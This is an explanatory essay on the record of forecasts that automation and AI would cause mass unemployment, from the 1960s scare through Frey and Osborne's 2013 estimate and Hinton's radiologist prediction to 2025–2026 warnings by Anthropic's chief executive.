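The 1960s warnings were correct for some workers, and even late. The Commission reported that the number of farmers and farmworkers had fallen from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Farm productivity had risen by 5.7 percent a year, but demand for food was limited, and farm output grew by just 1.4 percent a year. Many of those who left had little schooling and faced racial discrimination, and the Commission wrote that too many exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto. Michael had warned in 1962 that automation would hit Black workers disproportionately. In 1964 the unemployment rate for nonwhite workers was 9.8 percent, about twice the rate for whites.

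How fast a trade loses jobs matters as much as how many it loses. If 3 percent of workers retire each year, a trade that stops hiring can lose half its jobs in about 23 years without dismissing anyone. Coal mining lost 46 percent of its jobs in seven years, or more than 8 percent a year, so retirement could not have absorbed the loss. Competition from oil and gas caused much of the decline, but the cause made little difference to a miner in a town with no other employer.

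Bell wrote in The New York Review of Books in August 1965 that a printing craft faced extinction as computers replaced typesetting machines. He proposed cutting jobs only as fast as printers retired, which New York publishers had offered in a labor dispute. The union had refused and demanded that the current number of jobs be permanent. Bell also joked that without the dial telephone, the telephone industry would need every woman in the country as an operator.

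Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switching in more than half of the US telephone network, at a time when operating a switchboard was among the most common jobs for young American women. Cities switched over in different years, so the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross could compare cities that had switched with similar ones that had not. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), they found that most of the operator jobs disappeared. Young women who entered the labor market afterwards were about as likely to have work as before, because clerical and service jobs grew. But ten years after their city switched, existing operators were more likely than comparable women to be in a lower-paid occupation or not working.

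A warning about dial telephones would therefore have been right for a 30-year-old operator, even though a forecast that they would cause mass unemployment among women would have been wrong. National unemployment figures do not show this difference. Even in a good year, they hide a lot of movement in and out of unemployment. In 1964, an average of 3.9 million Americans were unemployed at any one time, but 14.1 million were unemployed at some point during the year.

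### How far the false alarm should lower belief today

The base-rate argument starts from the fact that such alarms recur. Ricardo worried about machinery in the early nineteenth century, and the US labor secretary did so in the 1920s. According to Bunk, a history website, a 1946 *Fortune* cover story predicted that the factory worker would soon be obsolete. After the alarm of the 1960s had faded, *The future of work* (1982), an article published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, described new office machines as "qualitatively different" from their predecessors. Machines did not cause permanent mass unemployment after any of these warnings.

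This record justifies doubt about the next warning, but not certainty that it is wrong. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event from a few cases as (successes + 1) / (trials + 2). If the postwar warnings count as one alarm, there have been four alarms and no catastrophes, so the estimated chance that the next alarm is right is 1/6, or about 17 percent. The exact number means little, because others could count the episodes differently, but four failed warnings are too few to justify an estimate close to zero. If the list were made up of warnings about particular trades, such as farming, coal, typesetting and switchboards, most of them would have been correct.

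Defenders of the 1960s warnings sometimes argue that the predictions were only early. Work's New Age (2014), a blog about employment, makes this case for the Triple Revolution memorandum and adds that there was no good reason to expect full employment at any time this century. Five years later, US unemployment was 3.5 percent. Years of low unemployment can't disprove a forecast with no deadline, so the claim that it was only early should count for little.

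A better reply is that a machine able to do most mental work would weaken the processes that kept people employed before. Farmworkers could move to factories and offices because tractors could not do the work there. If AI can learn a new task as quickly as a person can, new tasks no longer guarantee new jobs for people.

If machines do half the work in every occupation, each worker can produce twice as much, and people must buy twice as much to keep employment steady. If machines do 90 percent, purchases must rise tenfold, and at 99 percent a hundredfold. If they do all of it, no increase in demand creates a job. Over the eighteen years from 1947 to 1965, purchases had to rise by only about 80 percent to offset productivity growth. People might still find work beside highly capable machines, but a worker competing with software that costs $2 an hour may not earn enough to live on.

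Taylor concedes that today's technology could be different and that nobody can prove otherwise in advance. He is still wary of the argument that it is different, because people in every period have found their own machines unprecedented. Michael made the same argument about automation in 1962, when he wrote that it was probably so different in degree as to be different in kind. His evidence included a program that played checkers better than its programmer.

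Observers can check more of the claims about automation today than they could in the 1960s. Bell could answer Michael by citing a *Fortune* report that no major US industry had a fully automated process ten years after computers came into use. He could also cite a federal survey of 1,325,000 government employees, which found that computers had displaced only 1,628 people in three years and that no more than 2 percent of those had lost their jobs. Today AI does much of the work of writing software, so a listener who dismisses its abilities because Simon's prediction for 1985 was wrong is ignoring better evidence.

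The history is more relevant to whether machines' abilities will lead to unemployment. Studies for the Commission found that a major discovery could take 14 years to reach its first commercial use and another five to have a large effect on the economy. AI has spread faster than that, but as of March 2026 Anthropic had still not found a clear effect on unemployment. The 1960s are therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts that predict mass unemployment soon merely because the machines are impressive. They become a weaker reason as AI takes on more of the tasks that displaced workers would otherwise move into.

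## The 2013 estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk

In September 2013, nearly fifty years after the automation scare of the 1960s had faded, the Oxford working paper *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that about 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation. Carl Benedikt Frey is an economic historian and Michael Osborne works on machine learning. Their paper became the most cited source for the fear that machines would take half of all jobs, and later a popular example of a failed forecast. But Frey and Osborne had estimated which jobs machines might become able to do, and had declined to predict how many would disappear.

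### How Frey and Osborne got 47 percent

Most of the technology Frey and Osborne had in mind was not yet in wide use, so no employment data could show its effects, and they started with expert judgment. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labeled 70 occupations from a US government database 1 or 0, depending on whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the job, assuming enough data were available. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, and they labeled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

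They then had to extend these labels to the other 632 occupations. They argued that machines would struggle longest with three kinds of work: handling objects in cluttered places, creative work, and work that depends on understanding people. They picked nine ratings from the database, such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation, that measure how much of this work an occupation requires. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is near the bottom and open-heart surgery is near the top.

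A statistical classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, then looked for patterns linking the nine ratings to the 70 labels. It gave every occupation a score f, which a standard formula turns into a probability:

probability of automation = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, a score of 2 gives 88 percent and a score of −2 gives 12 percent.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labeled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. It scored an occupation labeled automatable above one labeled not automatable about 89 percent of the time. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern but not that they were right, because the classifier would have done just as well with labels from experts who consistently misjudged a type of work.

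Frey and Osborne called an occupation "high risk" if its probability of automation was at least 0.7. These occupations accounted for 47 percent of the 138 million jobs in the study. An occupation with a million workers and a probability of 0.71 would add a million jobs to the total, while one with a probability of 0.69 would add none.

Nothing in the data favors 0.7 over another cut-off. The Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, recalculated the total with different ones:

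| Cut-off for "high risk" | Share of US jobs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.6 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 48% |
| 0.8 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 31% |

(Their figure for 0.7 is a point higher than the original, probably because they left out the self-employed.)

### What they did and did not claim

Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, all of which affect whether an employer replaces workers with machines. They considered only the jobs that existed in 2010, so their figure includes no new ones. They also gave no date, writing that high-risk jobs might be automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

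Other sentences in "The Future of Employment" make the misreading easier to understand. Frey and Osborne wrote that readers could treat the probabilities as "a rough timeline", and that high-risk occupations would probably be automated "relatively soon". They described a first wave of automation in transport, office support and factory work, followed by a plateau while engineers worked on the harder problems.

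The timeline does not follow from the method, because a probability of 0.95 expresses confidence that machines could do a job, not how soon they will do it. Coelli and Borland add that the two waves are probably an artifact. The experts labeled 37 of the 70 occupations automatable, almost an even split, and the formula pushes most occupations toward a probability of 0 or 1. A chart of the results therefore shows two clusters with a gap between them, regardless of how automation actually proceeds.

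Coelli and Borland also doubt some of the experts' labels. The experts marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although auditors interview staff and interpret what they find. The experts also had to assume that the necessary data existed, although collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs. Part of this objection is weaker now, because it relied on the view, common in 2019, that AI could not do interpretive work.

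Some of Frey and Osborne's judgments also look different now. They expected legal writing and truck driving to be automated soon, but not persuasion. AI systems have since competed with professional fundraisers for real donations. They were more accurate in writing that much of a software engineer's work might soon be automatable. That has largely come true without eliminating the engineers, which fits their distinction between what machines can do and what happens to employment.

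### From "at risk" to "eliminated"

As other people repeated the figure, they dropped its qualifications. SwissCognitive's *The robots are coming, and they'll probably take your job* (2019) kept "at risk" but changed "perhaps a decade or two" to "by the mid-2030s". American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* said the two researchers had "projected job losses". ITIF's *Oops* (2022), a critical commentary, said they had estimated that 47 percent of jobs "would likely be eliminated by technology over the next 20 years", and then pointed out that this had not happened. The trade magazine IndustryWeek ran the piece as *Nine Years on, Predicted AI Job Loss Hasn't Happened* (2022), with a line under the headline saying that 47 percent of jobs "would go the way of the buggy whip".

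Even a July 2022 article from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which correctly reports the claim as 47 percent of jobs at risk, later calls it a forecast of a 47 percent decline in the total number of jobs. Total jobs would have fallen that much only if almost none of the displaced workers found new kinds of work.

The figure also reached policymakers. According to the New Statesman, President Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and the Bank of England adopted the method, and an architect of Finland's 2017–2018 basic income trial cited the study. Other researchers applied the US probabilities to occupations in their own countries and got 35 percent for Finland and 59 percent for Germany. These estimates all depend on the same 70 labels, though a newspaper reader could mistake them for independent confirmations. Coelli and Borland made this point to a general audience in The Conversation's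 *Should we believe headlines claiming nearly half of all jobs will be lost* and traced most such stories to this one study.

News coverage also exaggerated lower estimates. In 2018 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, estimated that 14 percent of jobs in 32 countries had at least a 70 percent chance of being automatable, and that another 32 percent had a chance between 50 and 70 percent. A news article reposted by the Center for Jobs reported that this put 210 million jobs at risk. If 210 million were 14 percent of the total, those countries would have had 1.5 billion workers, more than their entire population. The number makes sense only if it includes both groups, which lowers the cut-off for "at risk" from 70 percent to 50 and more than triples the share of jobs at risk, from 14 percent to 46.

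Researchers who study public opinion have used the estimate too. Aoki and colleagues gave employees figures of 14 and 47 percent for the share of jobs AI could replace. The first matches the OECD's estimate and the second matches Frey and Osborne's.

### Why counting tasks gave 9 percent

In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, published by the OECD in 2016, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn re-estimated how many jobs were at risk. They objected that Frey and Osborne had treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. Machines usually take over particular tasks, and people with the same job title do different mixes of tasks.

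Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, so their method counts every clerk as high risk. But a survey of individual workers found that only 24 percent of clerks did their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. If teamwork and dealing with people are hard to automate, only those clerks have jobs that a machine could do entirely. For retail salespeople, the probability was 92 percent, but only 4 percent worked without group work or face-to-face contact. That would reduce the number of high-risk retail sales jobs in the United States from about 4.4 million, the 2019 total, to about 175,000.

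Arntz and colleagues took a survey in which workers reported their tasks, and fitted a model relating those tasks, along with traits such as education and pay, to Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities. The model then predicted a separate probability for each worker. Only 9 percent of US workers had a probability of 70 percent or higher. That share also averaged 9 percent across 21 countries, and ranged from 6 percent in South Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

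The new estimate is not independent evidence about what machines can do, because its model is based on Frey and Osborne's probabilities. It also doesn't show how many jobs could be lost when software takes over only part of each one. Suppose ten clerks each spend six hours a day on the ledgers and two hours talking to colleagues and customers, and software takes over the ledgers. No clerk's job was fully automatable, but only 20 hours of work a day remain, enough for three people. The other seven might move on to new tasks, as Arntz and colleagues found many workers had done in the past, or the employer might let them go. Job losses could therefore exceed 9 percent, though the 47 percent figure is not a forecast of them.

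Coelli and Borland, who are critical of the 47 percent estimate, also think the lower figure comes mainly from coarser data. The survey sorted workers into only 39 broad occupational groups. If a group were split equally between two occupations, one with a 95 percent probability of automation and the other with 35 percent, Frey and Osborne's method would put half of its workers at high risk. But if the survey's questions don't distinguish the two occupations well, the model will predict something near the average, 65 percent, for all of them, and none will be above the 70 percent cut-off for high risk.

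According to Hyee, the OECD estimated in 2018, using more detailed data, that 10 percent of US jobs were at risk, which is still far below 47 percent. The two estimates measure somewhat different things, and both depend on the cut-off chosen for counting a job as at risk.

Workers' expectations were closer to the low estimates. In a German survey that Arntz and colleagues cite, 13 percent of employees thought it likely or very likely that a machine would replace them, while the re-estimate for Germany was 12 percent. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the workers were predicting whether they would be replaced and the economists were rating whether replacement was feasible. But if someone read in 2016 that 59 percent of German jobs were at risk and did not worry about their own, their reaction may have been reasonable.

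### What happened to the "high-risk" jobs

Frey and Osborne set no deadline, so employment figures cannot strictly prove their estimate wrong. The number of cashiers may be growing even though machines could replace them. But other people turned the estimate into a forecast, and the figures can test that.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics looked at 27 occupations that well-known writings on automation had cited as threatened. Together they grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than US jobs overall (6.6 percent). The number of heavy truck drivers rose by 9 percent and the number of interpreters and translators by 49 percent. A 47 percent loss over 20 years implies a decline of roughly a quarter per decade. Between 1999 and 2018, occupations that shrank by a quarter or more per decade accounted for only 9 percent of jobs.

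Some occupations did shrink sharply in the decade to 2018, with telemarketers losing 51 percent of their jobs and computer programmers 41 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected declines of 11 and 3 percent. Frey and Osborne had argued that the Bureau's projections lag behind technology, and it did badly underestimate these two declines, though offshoring and older software may have caused some of the losses.

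Coelli and Borland tested Frey and Osborne's probabilities directly against US employment from 2013 to 2018. The line that best fits the data is:

job growth over five years (percent) = 13.0 − 6.6 × probability of automation

Employment in an occupation with a probability of automation of 0 would have grown by 13 percent, and in one with a probability of 1 by about 6 percent. The riskiest occupations therefore grew more slowly, as Frey and Osborne's ranking would suggest, but they still grew. The ranking added little to what economists already knew. Once Coelli and Borland accounted for whether an occupation consisted mainly of routine work, the 6.6-point gap in growth fell to 2.7 points, small enough to be due to chance.

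The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) checked the organization's own 14 percent estimate in 21 countries. Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by 6 percent in the riskier half of occupations and by 18 percent in the safer half. Total employment rose in every country, and countries with more high-risk jobs did no worse than others. These averages hide large errors for individual occupations. Food preparation assistants had the highest estimated risk of the 38 occupations but the second-fastest growth. Employment of clerical support workers outside the main office categories fell by 13.5 percent.

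These checks all end before the pandemic and ChatGPT, so they can't show whether language models will displace people. They do show that an exposure estimate can be useful for ranking occupations but nearly useless for predicting total employment. A journalist who uses the ranking to predict total employment repeats the mistake that turned the 47 percent estimate into a false alarm. Readers who then trust the next warning less are responding sensibly to the record they have seen, even though Frey and Osborne never made the prediction that failed.

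Frey has since tried to correct the record. *Automation and the future of work* (Frey), a post written on behalf of both researchers, again describes the 47 percent as a share of jobs "at risk" and compares it with the 9 percent. SwissCognitive reported in 2019 that Frey's book *The Technology Trap* aimed to calm some of the hysteria, and that Frey wanted a more nuanced reading of the figure and thought public resistance to technology could strongly affect job creation. In a November 2026 interview, *Carl Benedikt Frey* (Partridge, 2026), Frey explained why new technology, including AI, does not necessarily raise productivity. A firm that makes the same output with fewer workers has by definition raised its productivity, so if AI barely raised productivity, it could not have replaced many people.

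### The same slide with language models

Since 2023, most published figures on AI and jobs have measured exposure to language models, and the workers they identify as exposed differ from those in the 2013 estimate. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, reports that Frey and Osborne's probabilities fall as wages rise, with a correlation of −0.56, while an average of several exposure measures rises with wages, with a correlation of 0.30. The warnings in 2013 were mostly for low-paid workers, and a decade later they were for lawyers and analysts, so both groups have some reason to wonder how stable such rankings are.

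The newer figures are also increasingly used to predict as well as describe. Mouchel and colleagues report that the OECD, the International Monetary Fund, the International Labour Organization and the World Economic Forum all use task-based exposure to describe which workers AI may affect, while other researchers use it to predict unemployment. Studies of employment in 2026 still relied on scores that GPT-4 produced in 2023 without evidence about how each task is done in practice.

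In the 2023 scores, general pediatricians have an exposure of 48 percent, almost the same as Frey and Osborne's 47 percent. This does not mean that AI could do half of a pediatrician's job, though a reader could easily take it that way. For example, if 96 percent of pediatricians' tasks scored 0.5, the score given when a speed-up needs additional software, and the rest scored 0, their exposure would be 48 percent even though a language model alone could not halve the time needed for any task. Mouchel and colleagues cite pediatricians as a case where the 2023 scores may overstate what AI can do.

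Data on actual use are a weaker check than they appear. Anthropic's measure of how much people use Claude for each task counts a task only if its 2023 score was at least 0.5, so it would show no use for a task that scored 0, even if people often used Claude for it.

In November 2026 Mouchel and colleagues published their own index, based on seven AI models' ratings of nearly 19,000 combinations of occupations and tasks. They state that an occupation's score "is not the share of an occupation that will be automated", and describe exposure as a signal of where AI could plausibly be applied. Some journalists now make the same distinction. According to the summary of Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026), AI may take over many tasks within jobs, but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

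Mouchel and colleagues also want anyone who publishes such an index to report how the result changes under other reasonable choices. By that standard, Frey and Osborne would have reported that about 31 to 64 percent of US jobs were at high risk, depending on the cut-off.

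## The 2016 forecast that AI would replace radiologists

Frey and Osborne gave no deadline for their 47 percent estimate, but the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel prize, gave a timeframe for his forecast. On October 27, 2016, he said on a panel at a conference in Toronto held by Creative Destruction Lab, a program for start-ups, that "people should stop training radiologists now." He compared radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. According to *Is the Singularity Near*, an essay on a website about MRI scanning, he called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten, but that there were already plenty of radiologists.

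The forecast's five-year deadline passed in October 2021 and its ten-year deadline in October 2026. These dates make it easier to check than most forecasts, although "do better than radiologists" could mean better at spotting one disease or better at the whole job.

Gans, an economist who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage objected, although the panel included two other leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton. Gans separates Hinton's prediction that software would read scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on software but had no special knowledge of what else radiologists do, how hospitals buy and use technology, or how many scans doctors would order, all of which the advice also depended on.

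The advice would have made sense even if the change took ten years, provided that software that read scans better really did leave radiologists without work. A US radiologist needs four years of medical school and usually five years of residency, so a student who started in the fall of 2016 would have finished in 2025, about a year before Hinton's ten years were up.

### What happened to radiologists

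Many AI tools for radiology did arrive. By the end of 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, had authorized 1,430 devices that use AI, 1,094 of them for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) gives a total of 1,614 in September 2026, of which 76 percent, or roughly 1,230, were for radiology.

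The standard for authorization is low, though. Nearly all the devices went through a process that requires makers to show that a product is similar to one already on the market. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) found registered forward-looking trials for only 34 of the devices it reviewed, and studies of outcomes such as death or hospital readmission for only three.

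The number of active US radiologists still grew by about 10 percent in ten years, according to an economist Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed in July 2026 for *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. In May 2026 employers had 7,469 open postings for radiologists, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives a slightly earlier figure of $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over those years, so pay rose by about a tenth after inflation.

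Hospitals also offered more training places than ever. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) counted 1,478 in diagnostic and interventional radiology, 5 percent more than in 2025. APDR, the association of radiology program directors, reported 15.5 percent fewer applicants in diagnostic radiology than in 2023. There were still about 1.6 applicants for each place. The figures don't show whether AI caused the drop in applicants.

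Some of the evidence people now cite against Hinton's forecast is irrelevant to it. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports in its headline that the San Francisco Bay Area is 600 imaging technologists short. Technologists operate the scanners, but Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who interpret the images. The shortage of radiologists also has causes unrelated to AI, because an aging population and wider health insurance have increased demand for care. AI may have slightly reduced the need for radiologists while other changes increased it by more.

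### Why better software did not mean fewer radiologists

A radiologist examining an abdominal scan looks for hundreds of possible diseases, while most radiology software looks for one. In *Premature Autopsy*, a 2026 book excerpt, Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a program that found a fracture in one forearm bone but missed another an inch away, in a bone its makers had not trained it on.

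Running a hundred such programs on every scan would not solve the problem. If each program wrongly flagged 5 percent of healthy scans, and their mistakes were unrelated, a healthy scan would get five false alarms on average. Fewer than one healthy scan in a hundred would get none (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6 percent), and a doctor would have to look at the rest.

Software that does well in a test can also do much worse in a hospital. In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But Mousa reports that accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals whose data the developers did not use, partly because equipment and record-keeping differ. Tests also tend to use clear cases, since developers leave out blurry images and disputed diagnoses. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for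 bleeding.

Software for reading mammograms had already done well in trials and then disappointed in clinics. The FDA approved it in 1998, after trials in which doctors found breast cancer better with it than without it, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74 percent of US mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002 had already found that doctors at the seven clinics that adopted the software ordered 20 percent more biopsies without finding more cancer. A 2004 experiment suggests that the software could also do harm. Specialists who saw its prompts caught barely half of the cancers, while specialists who read the same films unaided caught 68 percent. The specialists using the software apparently took the absence of a prompt to mean that a film was clean.

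Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, staff radiologists spent 36 percent of their time on it and the rest on other work, such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If software did all the reading and the other work grew in proportion to the number of scans, a department that had needed 100 radiologists would need 64 for the same number of scans. It would need 100 again if the number of scans rose by about 56 percent (1 / 0.64 ≈ 1.56).

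Scanning has grown that much before. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images. At one hospital in Vancouver, radiologists became 27 percent more productive on plain X-rays and 98 percent more productive on CT scans within a year. Doctors ordered more scans when they could get results sooner, and imaging per insured American rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008. Mousa knows of no layoffs. Scanners also got faster in those years, so digital images don't account for the whole increase. The 36 percent figure is a poor guide for radiologists who read scans from home all day, and they have more to fear from software than colleagues who also see patients.

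Even a program that reads scans perfectly faces legal and financial obstacles. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, pay for a reading only if a licensed physician does the final check. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that no physician has reviewed, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. A hospital that let software sign its reports could go unpaid and have to cover any damages itself.

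These obstacles limit what people in other jobs can learn from radiology. Gans thinks the radiologists' survival should make everyone more confident, because their work looked so easy to automate. But few other workers are covered by a payment rule that requires a human signature. Mousa notes that on Facebook and Instagram, where no such rule applies, machines make 94 and 98 percent of decisions about removing posts.

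### The students who believed it

Wachter reports that graduates of US medical schools filled only 41 percent of the country's radiology training places in 2020 because students had decided the specialty, which had always been highly competitive, was too risky. By 2024, after students had seen the salaries and job advertisements, the number choosing diagnostic radiology had nearly doubled. Wachter gives no figure for 2016, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came after Hinton's remark.

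Surveys of students link fear of AI to career choices. *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* covers 101 medical students in São Paulo, of whom 26 had at some point considered radiology. Eleven of the 26 had dropped the idea because of AI, and seven for other reasons. Among the 281 students in *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, 9.6 percent said they would change their choice of specialty because of AI and another 33.8 percent said they might. Students who wanted to do radiology were more hesitant than the rest.

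Both samples are small, and people don't always know why they changed their minds. The students' worries may also have come from sources other than Hinton. About two-thirds of the São Paulo students said they didn't know much about AI.

Still, some of these students changed their plans, unlike the workers in Golin and Rauh's experiment, who did not change theirs when they learned that their risk was higher than they had thought. Hinton was a founder of the technology he was discussing, and he named a single occupation. His audience could also act on the warning easily, because a student who has not yet chosen a specialty can choose one other than radiology, whereas a 45-year-old bookkeeper has to give up a career.

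Even a student who thought Hinton was probably wrong could have had good reason to avoid radiology. Suppose the student values a career in radiology at 100 if the jobs last and 40 if they don't, and values the next-best specialty at 90. If p is the chance that the jobs disappear, radiology is worth 100 − 60p on average, which is less than 90 whenever p is above one in six. A student who thought Hinton had a 20 percent chance of being right would therefore have done better on average to choose the other specialty.

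The forecast failed, and students who would have preferred radiology but avoided it out of caution missed out on a well-paid specialty with thousands of vacancies. Others ignored the warning, including a doctor who was in college in 2016 and by 2024 was a second-year radiology resident writing in The New Republic.

Patients would have been harmed far more if the people running training programs had also followed the advice to stop training radiologists. The programs offered about 1,100 places in diagnostic radiology in 2018 and 12 percent more by 2025. If they had stopped admitting people in 2017, there would have been five fewer classes, or about 5,500 fewer radiologists, by 2026. That is nearly three-quarters of the number of vacancies employers were advertising in May 2026. Because the programs kept growing and other graduates could take the places that US students left, the forecast cannot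 be the main cause of the radiologist shortage.

### Hinton's later comments, and what AI can do with scans now

*Is the Singularity Near* recounts that Hinton changed his view within months, after learning how much radiologists do besides reading scans. But Mukherjee's 2017 *New Yorker* article, *AI versus MD*, quoted him repeating the forecast with the same timeline of five years, perhaps ten. In May 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that he now expected AI to make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient".

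If the forecast covered only image analysis, it is easier to defend, but it no longer supports the advice to stop training radiologists, who also do other work. The claim that the forecast was right about the direction of change has no deadline, so nobody can check it as they could the original forecast.

The forecast missed its date, but AI has done well at reading scans. In a Swedish trial that Wachter describes, about 80,000 women had mammograms read either by the usual two radiologists or first by AI. When AI flagged nothing suspicious, only one radiologist checked the scan. Screening with AI detected 20 percent more cancers and cut radiologists' reading by 44 percent. A radiologist still looked at every scan, and the reduction came from dropping the second reader, whom most US clinics don't use.

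Newer systems are less limited to one disease. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, describes tools that measure tumors, move urgent scans to the front of the line and draft preliminary interpretations. In September 2026, a month before Hinton's ten years ran out, *Science* published a paper on a general-purpose model from Alibaba's research academy. A Chinese report, 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), calls it the first expert-level general imaging AI. The headline begins "Hinton was wrong!", but such a model is much closer to what he predicted than anything available in 2021.

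Some hospital managers think the software is ready. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" immediately, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* quotes a narrower claim by another hospital chief, David Lubarsky, that AI is right 99.97 percent of the time on essentially negative scans of low-risk patients. But a program that called every scan normal would score 100 percent on negative scans, so hospitals would also need to know how many cancers the AI misses.

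Wachter expects that radiology will eventually need fewer people, or the same number to read far more scans, but that the change will take several decades. General-purpose models could shorten that time because they remove the need to run a separate program for each disease. They do not change who pays when a reading is wrong, or Medicare's requirement that a physician make the final reading. Those depend on insurers and lawmakers, whose decisions are hard to predict from progress in the software.

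## Warnings from the heads of AI companies, 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a far broader forecast than Hinton's, which concerned one occupation. He said in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push US unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He expected losses in technology, finance, law and consulting, among other fields.

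Amodei told Axios that his forecast "sounds crazy, and people just don't believe it." Most Americans did already believe part of it, since they had told the Pew Research Center that they expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years. But Amodei was talking about five years at most, and about a level of unemployment that the US has seen only in severe slumps.

### The forecast in numbers

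About 170 million Americans are working or looking for work, so each percentage point of unemployment is about 1.7 million people. A rise in the rate from 4 to 10 percent would put about 10 million more people out of work, and a rise from 4 to 20 percent would put out about 27 million more.

Losing half of entry-level office jobs would not necessarily raise unemployment that much. For the losses to reach 10 million, there would have to be 20 million such jobs, and none of the people who lost or missed out on them could find other work. For the losses to reach 27 million, there would have to be 54 million. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* classes 62 percent of US workers, or roughly 100 million people, as knowledge workers, and more than half of them can't be beginners. Unemployment of 20 percent would therefore require AI to displace many experienced workers too, or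 to set off a wider slump.

Axios also described how the losses would happen. AI systems would match people on more and more tasks while the government said little and most workers took little notice. Then, almost all at once, managers would notice the savings. They would stop creating positions, stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace existing staff with AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks on their own. If Amodei is right, job advertisements should fall before layoffs rise.

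The forecast has a time window, May 2026 to May 2030, but no probability. Amodei said AI "could" do this, and a listener can't tell whether that meant a 10 percent chance or a 60 percent one.

### How Amodei restated it

In *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes how Amodei's message changed over the following year. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that would take over less skilled work first and more skilled work later. He warned that it might leave a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay.

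In May 2026 Amodei sounded more hopeful. At an Anthropic event for the financial industry, where he shared the stage with JPMorgan Chase head Jamie Dimon, he brought up the Jevons paradox. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper power. Amodei applied the idea to office work. If AI does 90 percent of a job, people can spend all their time on the remaining 10 percent and produce about ten times as much, which keeps them all employed only if customers want that much. He also warned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and that an economy under unusual strain might suffer a "big disruption." Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, points out that the hopeful argument fails when change is this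 fast, because new demand takes time to appear.

A month later Amodei was gloomier again, writing in a June essay that lasting job loss "may be an intrinsic property of the technology" (quoted in Business Today, *We should do everything we can to prevent it*, 2026). He denied trying to be a "prophet of doom" and said he wanted governments and companies to have time to adapt (Huamani, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI*, 2026).

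His company was more cautious about numbers. In the Economic Policy Framework it published that month, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it could not confidently forecast AI's abilities even a few years ahead, or say how much displacement to expect. It proposed policies for unemployment of about 5 percent, about 10 percent and an unprecedented level. At 5 percent, the government would insure part of the wages of people who had to take worse-paid jobs. At 10 percent, it would extend unemployment benefits and could slow the pace at which firms replaced workers. People can support these policies without believing that unemployment will reach 10 percent.

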